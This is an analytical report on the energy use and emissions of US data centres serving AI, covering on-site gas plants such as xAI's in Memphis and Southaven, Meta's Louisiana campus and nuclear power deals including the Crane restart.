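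The senior author, the biostatistician Francesca Dominici, explained the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026). No authoritative public list of such data centres existed, so the team compiled its own and checked every site against satellite images. It then estimated each site's electricity use between May 2024 and April 2025, modelling a range of server loads because operators rarely publish theirs. The team used data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to assign each site the emissions of the power plants on its regional grid. It chose not to rely on companies' sustainability reports, and it published its code.

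| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in the year | 82 TWh | 68–99 TWh |
| Share of all US electricity | 1.8% | 1.5–2.2% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 25.7 million tonnes | 21–31 million tonnes |

Dividing emissions by electricity use gives about 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour at the bottom, middle and top of the range. Nearly all the uncertainty the team reported therefore comes from not knowing how much electricity the data centres use, which each operator could read off its own meters.

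About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, including 38% from gas and 15% from coal. This is close to the IEA's mix for American data centres. The similarity offers some reassurance but not independent confirmation, because both estimates rely on the mix of local grids.

The sites are also concentrated in a few states. Virginia's 142 sites used about 21 TWh, Oregon's 11, Ohio's 9 and Iowa's 7, and those four states account for more than half the total. Electricity in Wyoming was more than twice as carbon-intensive as in Oregon. About a quarter of the demand was in regions with dirtier grids than the national average, according to Dominici.

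The last peer-reviewed estimate, which used 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WGAU, reports that several outside experts found the new study's conclusions realistic and its use of modelling reasonable given how little companies disclose. Dominici also told the Associated Press that the emissions equal those of "an entire state like Michigan". This appears to be a mistake, because Dominici's written account gives Michigan as an example of a state whose electricity use is close to the study's upper estimate.

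The study has the same weakness as other grid averages, and it gives companies no credit for wind and solar farms that their contracts helped to build elsewhere. But it also leaves out most American data centres. Its 82 TWh is about a third of the Öko-Institut's total for the country in 2025, although the periods differ slightly. The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry. In *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, Edwards (2026) reports a warning from the lead author, Gianluca Guidi, that electricity use and emissions "could already be substantially larger now in 2026".

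### How much more renewable electricity the call would require

The size of the task Guterres set can be estimated from the IEA's figures. If 27% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 was renewable, that was about 131 TWh. Supplying all of the 1,000 TWh projected for 2030 would take about 870 TWh more:

*1,000 − (0.27 × 485) ≈ 870 TWh a year*

Generating that much electricity would take a constant output of 99 gigawatts. Solar farms average about a fifth of their maximum output, so it would take roughly 500 gigawatts of solar capacity.

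This calculation applies the older fuel mix to 2025, but if the true share was 22% or 32%, the gap would change by only about 24 TWh. The demand projection matters more. With the April figure of 950 TWh, the gap is about 820 TWh. The calculation also compares yearly totals, so it leaves out the storage or extra generation needed to match supply with demand every hour.

The largest assumption is that every data centre in the world takes part. Guterres addressed "every major AI company", and many data centres belong to banks, telephone companies and governments. The gap is much smaller if his request covers only AI-focused sites, or only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which the IEA estimates used about 110 TWh in 2024, a little over a quarter of the total. The agency had to infer Amazon's share from figures for water. The table assumes that the four companies keep the same share of demand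 until 2030 and that 27% of the electricity in each group was renewable in 2025.

| Who takes part | Electricity use in 2030 | Additional renewable electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 1,000 TWh | about 870 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres only | 465 TWh | about 425 TWh |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | about 265 TWh | about 230 TWh |

The figure for the four companies is probably too low, because they are expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and their consumption grew by 20% in 2024. The figure also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese AI companies, except where they rent servers from one of the four.

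The IEA forecasts that renewable output worldwide will rise by about 1,000 TWh each year until 2030, with solar power adding over 600. Closing even the largest gap, 870 TWh, would take about a sixth of five years' growth. There will be enough new renewable electricity, but much of it will be on grids far from the data centres. Other customers also want it, to replace coal or charge electric cars, so technology companies would do more good by paying for plants beyond those already in the forecast.

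Some of the gap should close even if nobody acts on Guterres's call. If renewables reach about 40% of data centres' supply in 2030, as the IEA's 2025 projection implies, they would provide around 400 of the 1,000 TWh. Coal, gas and nuclear plants would generate most of the other 600 TWh.

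## New gas plants built for data centres

Most of data centres' gas power comes from plants that utilities built before the AI boom. Companies are now adding gas plants specifically for data centres, mostly in the United States. Either the developer builds one beside its servers, or a utility builds one for the grid to meet a planned data centre's demand.

The industry calls on-site plants "behind the meter" because their electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Some developers own the generators, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI does in Mississippi. Others hire a contractor, such as the pipeline company Williams, which is building its own plant at Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, according to S&P Global. About 80% of the behind-the-meter supply that data centres are turning to runs on gas, according to another S&P Global count.

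A utility needs state regulators' approval before it builds a plant. If they approve, it recovers the cost through its customers' bills, usually with a special contract for the data centre. Utility plants tend to be larger and more efficient than on-site ones. They also supply the whole grid, so whether the data centre keeps buying power affects other customers.

Turbine ownership also affects a company's carbon accounts. The company can't use energy certificates to reduce Scope 1 emissions from turbines it owns, but if a contractor owns the turbines and sells it the electricity, the same emissions count as the company's Scope 2 emissions.

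### Why developers choose gas

Developers build gas plants for data centres mainly for speed, because connecting a data centre to an American grid can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. In the study's mid-2026 edition, Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10–12 million a year for each megawatt of capacity.

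Fuel costs little compared with the revenue a data centre earns. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a year's supply for one megawatt costs about $220,000 in the most efficient kind of plant and $380,000 in a small turbine. The efficient plant saves $160,000 a year, but waiting a year for it means losing at least $10 million in revenue. Revenue isn't profit, but the gap is so wide that efficiency hardly affects the choice of plant.

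Developers also want power at every hour, and a gas plant can run at night and in calm weather. Solar farms with large batteries can meet much of this need, but they require more land and equipment. American policy has also made renewables less attractive. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that the IEA lowered its forecast for new US wind and solar power because of the phase-out of tax credits for renewables.

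AI servers' electricity demand can swing quickly, which strains on-site gas plants, so developers add batteries, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case some break down. The IEA warns that relying on on-site gas means building 30–70% more capacity than the data centre demands, so a 1 gigawatt (GW) site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity.

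Fuel prices are a weaker deterrent than Guterres's speech suggested. The war in the Middle East has raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. But even doubling the $4 gas price would add less than $400,000 a year per megawatt.

The shortage of turbines is a bigger obstacle. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to IEA findings in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Orders for all new gas plants reached 130 GW that year, the most in 25 years, according to IEA figures cited by Gabbatiss. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) puts turbine orders at just over 100 GW, second only to a peak in the early 2000s. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants, reports that manufacturers'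 backlogs now stretch through 2030.

Gabbatiss writes that turbine orders for data centres in the United States, and for some in the Middle East, are limiting the near-term supply for other countries. Since the start of 2025, American data centres with their own gas plants have committed more money to new turbines than any country except the United States.

### Faster machines that burn more gas

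Developers who can't get the turbines they want buy small turbines, piston engines or fuel cells instead. The most efficient gas plant is a combined-cycle plant, in which a turbine burns gas and its hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine. Small turbines skip the steam stage. Some are adapted from aircraft engines ("aeroderivative"), and some arrive on trailers. Piston engines work like a car's engine but produce a few megawatts each. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, but they still emit carbon dioxide.

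Efficiency determines how much carbon dioxide each machine emits. Natural gas releases about 0.202 tonnes for each MWh of heat it contains, so:

*Emissions per MWh of electricity = 0.202 ÷ efficiency*

The table applies that formula to typical efficiencies for new equipment. Older or partly loaded machines do worse.

| Machine | Efficiency | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
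| Combined-cycle plant | about 60% | 0.34 | Several years |
| Fuel cells | about 55% | 0.37 | Months to a year or so |
| Piston engines | about 45% | 0.45 | Months to two years |
| Small turbines | 35–40% | 0.51–0.58 | Months, if units are available |

A small turbine can emit about 70% more carbon dioxide than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. Developers are buying many less efficient machines. The capacity of piston engines in development for American data centres more than tripled to 45 GW in the first half of 2026, according to the Global Energy Monitor report *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). Engines and turbines without a steam stage make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centres, compared with 17% of other gas projects worldwide.

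Some developers have turned to unlikely suppliers for equipment. Thomas found a cruise ship engine maker with a data centre contract, and a developer that placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. More conventional deals continue. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the Houston company ERock announced the supply agreement in December 2026.

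Fuel cells avoid much of the local air pollution that people living near gas turbines complain about. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has applied for a Texas air permit for 4 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells to power a $24 billion computing centre at its Starbase site (Walton, 2026, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*). At full output, the fuel cells would still emit about 13 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

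### How many of these plants exist

Very few of the announced plants are running. The main counts differ partly because they cover different things.

| Source and date | What it counts | Planned or in development | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas worldwide | 114 GW | about 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| IEA, June 2026 | On-site gas, United States | 47 GW | not given | not given |
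| Thomas, mid-2026 | On-site plants, United States | about 88 GW | about 1.1 GW | about 2 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | Gas plants mainly for data centres, United States | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not given |

The BloombergNEF figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and the IEA total is in Kauf's slides. The planned totals include plants under construction. About 36% of the capacity Thomas found (32 GW) has permits, and 60% (54 GW) consists of announcements and early plans. By October 2026, Cleanview's count of announced capacity had passed 100 GW.

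Martos's figure for construction is about fifteen times Thomas's. She includes plants that serve data centres from elsewhere, which he leaves out. He also checks satellite images to see whether anyone is building the power plant itself. Fermi America, for example, describes its giant Project Matador in Texas as under construction on its website, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found no noticeable activity there for months, because the company had no tenant and so couldn't raise the money.

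The 189 GW total is therefore a poor guide to what developers will build. More than half of the projects have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Only about 30% of proposed American gas projects have started operating, according to an estimate by Thomas quoted by Human Progress. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would start operating, not necessarily all by 2030.

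The IEA expects much less on-site gas than that. It estimates that 15 to 27 GW could be supplying data centres worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business. That range looks plausible, since Cleanview expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending on permits and delays.

If operators install 50% more capacity than they need, the 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators would supply a constant 10 to 18 GW, or roughly 88 to 158 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 9–17% of the 950 terawatt-hours that the IEA projected in April 2026 for data centres in 2030. On-site gas would supply a substantial minority of their electricity, and most data centres would continue to draw from the grid.

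### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, accounted for about three quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found operating in mid-2026. Their turbines could produce 1,498 MW. xAI began trucking in mobile machines in 2024, and Cleanview's satellite images later showed nearly 60 turbines across the two sites. At Colossus 1, the company ran turbines before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

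The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that they would not need a permit. It considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to a lawsuit filed that month by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

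The plaintiffs say the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its figures are for potential emissions, so the plant may have emitted less.

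In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let an xAI affiliate build a permanent plant with 41 turbines in place of the 27, the Mississippi Free Press reports. The draft permit gave their total capacity as about 1,200 MW, according to comments the NAACP submitted. The NAACP and two other groups appealed against the permit a month after the vote.

On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit over the original turbines, rejecting xAI's argument that they were exempt as mobile sources. She found that the state regulator had told xAI its view, but that this view didn't bind the court. On 19 October the same court had rejected a Justice Department attempt to end the case. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The 30 October ruling didn't settle whether xAI must pay.

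### OpenAI's Stargate sites in Texas

Stargate is a data centre programme led by OpenAI with Oracle and other partners. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, planned about 360 MW of on-site gas capacity alongside a grid connection. In *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, Simon (2026) published thermal images from late March 2026 that show one of the site's ten turbines running. Simon also found that Texas regulators let AI data centres across the state start up new sources of pollution without public notice or environmental review.

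Another Stargate site, in nearby Shackelford County, depends on much more gas. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, Stargate Frontier, for OpenAI and has contracted the power plant out to VoltaGrid. VoltaGrid first got a permit for 210 engines totalling 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. On 19 November 2026, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines totalling 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). A satellite image from October shows the campus well into construction.

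That permit came days after Texas ended a two-month pause in approving gas plants for data centres. The state approved about 5 GW within the week, which brought its total to about 26 GW. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, campaigned on pausing permits but said she can't stop data centres that already have theirs. Thomas expects Texas to permit another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office. The upper figure depends on a 16 December vote on requests for hearings against a Chevron plant that would supply Microsoft.

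Permits have been harder to get elsewhere. New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at another Stargate site, and the site will probably miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant.

### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta chose to get power for Hyperion, its data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, from the utility Entergy. In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy build three 754 MW gas plants for $3.2 billion, over objections from environmental, consumer and industrial groups, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

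Seven months later, Meta agreed to fund seven more plants. The new agreement adds 5.2 GW of gas and 2.5 GW of solar, according to *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (Wallace, 2026). Solar's share of the energy is far smaller than its share of the capacity. If the solar panels average a fifth of their maximum output and the gas plants run at 80%, solar would generate 4.4 terawatt-hours a year and gas about 36.

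The governor created a fast-track procedure in December 2025, and in April 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to apply it to the seven plants, with a decision due in December, according to Louisiana Radio Network (2026). Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan said this was enough time. On 2 December, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that local groups had gone to court to stop the vote, due on 16 December. The groups say the commission adopted the procedure without telling the public.

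Costs are also rising. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants already under construction has exceeded its original budget. The first three were supposed to cost about $1,400 per kilowatt, but Martos assumes $2,000 for new combined-cycle plants. At that price, the next seven would cost about $10 billion.

Entergy forecasts $2.65 billion in benefits to consumers. Arbaje (2026), in *Meta hides data center info*, argues that the expansion shifts more risk onto Entergy's other customers. Both could be right, because Meta's payments may hold down other customers' bills while its contract lasts, but someone will still have to pay for the plants if Meta later leaves or uses less power.

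IEEFA, a research group critical of new fossil fuel plants, says in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that the ten plants would be combined-cycle. That makes them cleaner per megawatt-hour than xAI's turbines, but their combined capacity would be about 7.5 GW. If they ran at 80% of capacity and emitted 0.34 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they would release about 18 million tonnes a year, roughly 70% of what the Harvard-led study estimated for 403 of America's largest data centres.

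### What a gigawatt of gas power emits

Most on-site gas plants probably emit 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, depending on the mix of machines. For a data centre that draws a constant gigawatt, the annual total is:

*1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes per MWh = 3.5 to 4.4 million tonnes*

The same data centre would cause about 2.7 million tonnes of emissions if it used the average grid supply for the American sites in the Harvard-led study. A developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection therefore usually gets dirtier electricity than the grid would have supplied.

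This total leaves out methane, the main component of natural gas, which leaks from wells, pipelines and compressors. A tonne of methane causes about 83 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 30 times as much over 100 years, because methane breaks down sooner.

Burning 16 tonnes of methane produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If leaks are a given percentage of the gas burned, their effect is:

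*Added emissions = carbon dioxide from the plant × (16 ÷ 44) × leakage rate × warming factor*

| Leakage, as a share of gas burned | Total over 100 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5–4.4 million tonnes | 3.5–4.4 million tonnes |
| 1% | 3.9–4.9 million tonnes | 4.6–5.7 million tonnes |
| 2% | 4.3–5.3 million tonnes | 5.6–7.0 million tonnes |
| 3% | 4.7–5.8 million tonnes | 6.7–8.3 million tonnes |

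The figures show one year's emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent. Most estimates of how much American gas leaks are between 1% and 3%, which adds roughly a tenth to a third to the emissions from burning it when warming is measured over a century, and 30% to 90% over 20 years. Piston engines can release more methane because some gas passes through them unburned. A company that reports only its own turbines' emissions leaves out leaks from wells and pipelines, which belong in Scope 3.

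*Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) reports that a handful of very large proposed data centre projects in the state would emit more than 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. That is about as much as 25 GW of piston engines would emit if they ran continuously. Many of the projects may never open, but Texas has already permitted about that much on-site gas capacity for data centres.

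### Is gas a bridge to cleaner power?

Developers often describe on-site gas as a bridge until a grid connection or cleaner supply arrives. Vantage is using gas this way at a data centre in Virginia. The local utility said a grid connection would take many years, so the company brought in eight gas turbines, which have supplied all of the data centre's power since September 2025. Vantage plans to connect it to the grid eventually.

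A grid connection would lower that site's emissions but wouldn't make its supply renewable. For a constant 1 GW load, switching from piston engines to the average grid supply in the Harvard-led study would cut emissions from 3.9 to 2.7 million tonnes a year. Further cuts would have to come from new clean plants.

Southaven is evidence against the bridge argument. The regulator excused xAI's trailer-mounted turbines from permits partly because they would stay for less than a year. The state then approved a larger, permanent gas plant to replace them and meet the continuing demand.

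Utility plants are even harder to treat as temporary. Combined-cycle plants commonly run for 30 years or more, while Meta's original contract with Entergy was for 15 years. Total emissions depend heavily on how long the gas plants run, as shown here for a constant 1 GW at 0.45 tonnes per MWh, excluding methane.

| Years on gas | Total carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 million tonnes |
| 15 | 59 million tonnes |
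| 30 | 118 million tonnes |

Even a 15-year contract that began in 2026 would run eleven years past Guterres's deadline.

Once a gas plant is built, its owner also has a financial reason to keep using it. The company has already paid for the plant, so new solar or wind power has to compete with little more than the cost of fuel and maintenance. Fuel for a piston engine costs about $34 per MWh at the gas price used earlier. Carbon prices, limits on running hours or much more expensive gas could weaken the reason to keep running the plant.

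Using the plant only as backup would avoid most of its emissions. A 1 GW plant that ran for 200 hours a year would emit about 90,000 tonnes, roughly 2% of what it would emit running constantly. But the data centre would need another reliable supply for the other 8,560 hours. Google's Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle is closer to that arrangement. It will pair a data centre with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas, according to Patel (2026), in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*. Its emissions will depend on how many hours the gas units run.

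Carbon capture is another option, though few developers have chosen it. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy most of the electricity from Broadwing, a planned 400 MW gas plant in Illinois whose developer intends to capture and bury about 90% of its carbon dioxide. American developers are planning gas plants for data centres with more than 400 times Broadwing's capacity in total. Capture doesn't prevent methane leaks before the gas reaches the plant, and the electricity still wouldn't be renewable.

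## Nuclear power deals

Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, which runs through the night as gas does but emits no carbon dioxide. Much of this power comes from reactors that were already running, and few of the new reactors the companies are helping to finance will open before 2031.

### What each kind of deal adds

Buying electricity from a running nuclear plant adds nothing to supply at first, because the reactor generates as much as it did before. The contract affects supply only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

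An uprate raises the output of an existing reactor. Operators make more steam by using more highly enriched fuel or more fresh fuel, and they upgrade the turbines, pumps, generators and transformers to handle it, according to *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026). More efficient turbines can also get more electricity from the same steam. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved more than 80 uprates between 2001 and 2010, so the method is well tested. But uprates could add only 3 to 8 gigawatts (GW) to a national fleet of about 98 GW. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, expects AI to add about 30 GW to its peak demand by 2030.

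A restart brings back a whole reactor's capacity, but very few closed American reactors are intact enough to reopen. New reactors could eventually add far more capacity. Most deals for new reactors involve small modular reactors (SMRs), which typically produce up to about 300 megawatts (MW) each. Developers hope to build them largely from factory-made parts.

The cost per kilowatt of nuclear projects varies widely. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, put the cost of its one restart at $1.6 billion for 835 MW, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. It is spending more than $4.3 billion on uprates for Google that add 890 MW, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. The last two large reactors that American utilities completed, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $16,000 per kilowatt.

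### The main deals

The table separates electricity that reactors already generate from capacity the deals would add.

| Buyer | Plant | Already running | Additional | Date for additional capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | 1,920 MW | none | – | Plant running |
| Amazon | Comanche Peak, Texas (Vistra) | up to 1,200 MW | none | – | Plant running |
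| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland (Constellation) | 500 MW | 190 MW | 2030–2032 | Signed in September |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois (Constellation) | about 1,090 MW | 30 MW | not announced | Plant running; contract starts in June 2027 |
| Meta | Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley, Ohio and Pennsylvania (Vistra) | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | probably after 2028 | Federal loan for uprates still conditional in October |
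| Google | Constellation plants in PJM | up to 2,700 MW | 890 MW | 2028–2032 | Signed in October |
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania (Constellation) | – | 835 MW | 2027 | Environmental review finished in September |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa (NextEra) | – | 615 MW | early 2029 | Federal loan closed; NRC approval pending in September |
| Google | Hermes 2, Tennessee (Kairos) | – | 50 MW | 2030 | NRC construction permit since 2024 |
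| Meta | Pike County, Ohio (Oklo) | – | 1,200 MW | 2030–2034 | In development |
| Meta | Two Natrium reactors (TerraPower) | – | 690 MW | 2032 at the earliest | In development |
| Amazon | Cascade, Washington (X-energy) | – | 320 MW | 2030s | In development |

Amazon's contract for Calvert Cliffs covers 690 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). In the table, this is assumed to include the 190 MW uprate. Google's 2,700 MW comes from "existing assets" in PJM, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Some of that may not be nuclear, since Constellation also owns gas- and oil-fired plants there.

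Smaller deals make little difference. Google is supporting uprates of about 96 MW at two Georgia plants and has agreed to buy up to half the output of Finland's Loviisa plant. Oracle wants to buy part of the output of Point Beach in Wisconsin, if state regulators approve.

Excluding Google's 2,700 MW, the contracts in the table cover about 6.9 GW from reactors already running. The restarts and uprates would add 3 GW. The new reactors would add another 2.3 GW, nearly all of it after 2030.

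### Restarting Crane

Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy its output for 20 years, and Constellation moved the planned reopening from 2028 to 2027.

Constellation needs the NRC's permission to restart the plant and has asked for an exemption and three licence amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The NRC found in September 2026 that a restart would have no significant environmental impact, but this finding didn't authorise the plant to run. The approvals would last only until April 2034, when the old licence was due to expire. Microsoft's contract would run to about 2047, so Constellation will also need the licence extension to 2054 that it plans to seek.

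Obtaining fuel is one of the easier steps, because Crane uses the same kind of low-enriched uranium as other American reactors. Construction mainly involves restoring or replacing old equipment, including the turbine, generator and main transformer. The cost seems to have held steady. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts the restart at about $1.6 billion, the same as Constellation's 2024 estimate. A federal loan covers $1 billion of that.

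The grid connection nearly became Crane's biggest delay. PJM agreed that the plant could reconnect in 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all its power might take until after 2030. Constellation chose to transfer to Crane the right to deliver 760 MW from two units at Eddystone, its gas and oil plant near Philadelphia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) granted the necessary waiver on 1 June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

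That is about 91% of Crane's capacity, but FERC said only that the transfer could "potentially" let the plant run fully before the end of 2030. Eddystone's two units can still generate without the transferred rights. They were due to retire in 2025, but the Energy Department ordered them to stay open.

Constellation told World Nuclear News that the restart was ahead of schedule. If so, Crane would be the first of the additional plants in the table to supply electricity.

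Duane Arnold is about two years behind Crane. It closed in 2020, and NextEra plans to reopen it by early 2029 under a 25-year contract with Google. Iowa's utility regulator issued a certificate in June 2026, and the federal government closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion in September (World Nuclear News, *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart*, 2026). Google is buying most of the plant's power, but regulators still have to approve the restart (Stan, *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*, 2026). Like Crane, the plant had a licence only until 2034, twenty years before Google's contract would end.

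### Building the first Natrium reactor

TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, is building its first Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. It will produce 345 MW, and heat stored in a tank of molten salt can raise output to 500 MW for several hours. The plant will supply the utility PacifiCorp, not a data centre company. But Meta's two reactors would use the same design, so they depend on TerraPower learning to build this one.

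TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC granted it in early 2026. The company still needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel.

Fuel supply has already delayed the project. Natrium needs uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, whereas ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%. Russia was the only commercial supplier of this fuel when TerraPower planned the plant. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower postponed the opening from 2028 to 2030. American companies are now trying to produce the fuel with federal support, but they are starting from very small quantities.

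TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site in June 2024. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September 2026, and TerraPower said it would invite new bids for the main engineering and construction contract, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reported that the companies had failed to agree on terms for the next phase. By 13 October TerraPower hadn't named a replacement, and the plans to house up to 1,600 workers were on hold because Bechtel had been choosing who would build the housing.

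TerraPower says work is continuing and the plant will still open in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). That is three years later than originally planned, and the hardest construction is still to come. The grid connection should be easier because the site is near an old coal plant that already has transmission lines.

In 2021 TerraPower estimated that its Kemmerer plant would cost up to $4 billion, with the federal government paying as much as half. At $4 billion, the plant would cost about $11,600 per kilowatt, six times as much as Crane. The first plant of a new design is usually expensive, and later ones may be cheaper, but whoever wins the new contract may charge more than Bechtel would have under the old one. Meta's first Natrium reactor is supposed to open as early as 2032, one year after Kemmerer. It would be surprising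 if the second plant of a new design opened so soon after the first, unless TerraPower starts building it before the first is finished.

### The 45 GW of conditional agreements

Data centre operators had conditional agreements to buy electricity from 45 GW of SMR projects in April 2026, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to IEA figures that Jones reports. If all those reactors opened and ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 355 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, more than a third of what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

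A conditional agreement requires the buyer to take the electricity only if certain conditions are met, usually that the developer gets a licence, raises the money and finishes the plant by an agreed date at an agreed price. If the developer fails, the buyer owes little or nothing. Some agreements are looser and only commit the two sides to negotiate binding contracts later, or give the buyer an option on reactors that nobody has designed a site for.

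The four SMR deals in the table show how much of a headline figure can be of this kind. The listed reactors add up to about 2.3 GW. But Google and Kairos are aiming for 500 MW by 2035, Meta has rights to the output of up to six more Natrium reactors, and Amazon and X-energy hope to build 5 GW by 2039. Including these plans and rights raises the total to about 9.5 GW. In December 2024 the data centre company Switch also signed a framework agreement with Oklo for 12 GW by 2044, with binding contracts to follow as projects reach milestones. If the IEA counted that agreement, it made up nearly half of the 2024 figure.

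Conditional agreements can still help get reactors built. They show investors that customers exist, and some buyers have put in money early. Amazon led a $500 million investment in X-energy, and Meta agreed to pay Oklo in advance for some of its electricity. But a bank won't usually lend billions of dollars against a promise that lapses if the plant is late. The 45 GW is best read as a measure of what data centre companies would like to buy, and the rise from 25 GW is weak evidence of how many reactors will open by 2030.

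### How much could arrive by 2030

The estimates below assume that each reactor runs 90% of the time, slightly less than the American average.

Restarts account for most of the additional capacity due by the end of 2030. It is harder to tell how much uprates will add by then, because Google expects to finish the Constellation ones only by the end of 2032. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Google's head of energy, Corio (2026), expects the company's restart and uprate deals to supply nearly a quarter of a 5 GW national goal by the end of the decade, or a little under 1,250 MW. Duane Arnold would provide 615 MW of that, which leaves about 600 MW for uprates.

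| Case | What opens by the end of 2030 | Capacity | Energy a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Crane and Duane Arnold | 1,450 MW | 11 TWh |
| Middle | Both restarts and the uprates Google expects by then | about 2,050 MW | 16 TWh |
| High | Both restarts, every uprate in the table and in Georgia, Hermes 2 and one 75 MW Oklo reactor | about 3,200 MW | 25 TWh |

The high case requires several owners to finish ahead of their own schedules, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The deals could also add less than the low case. If Duane Arnold were delayed by two years, they would add only Crane's 6.6 TWh.

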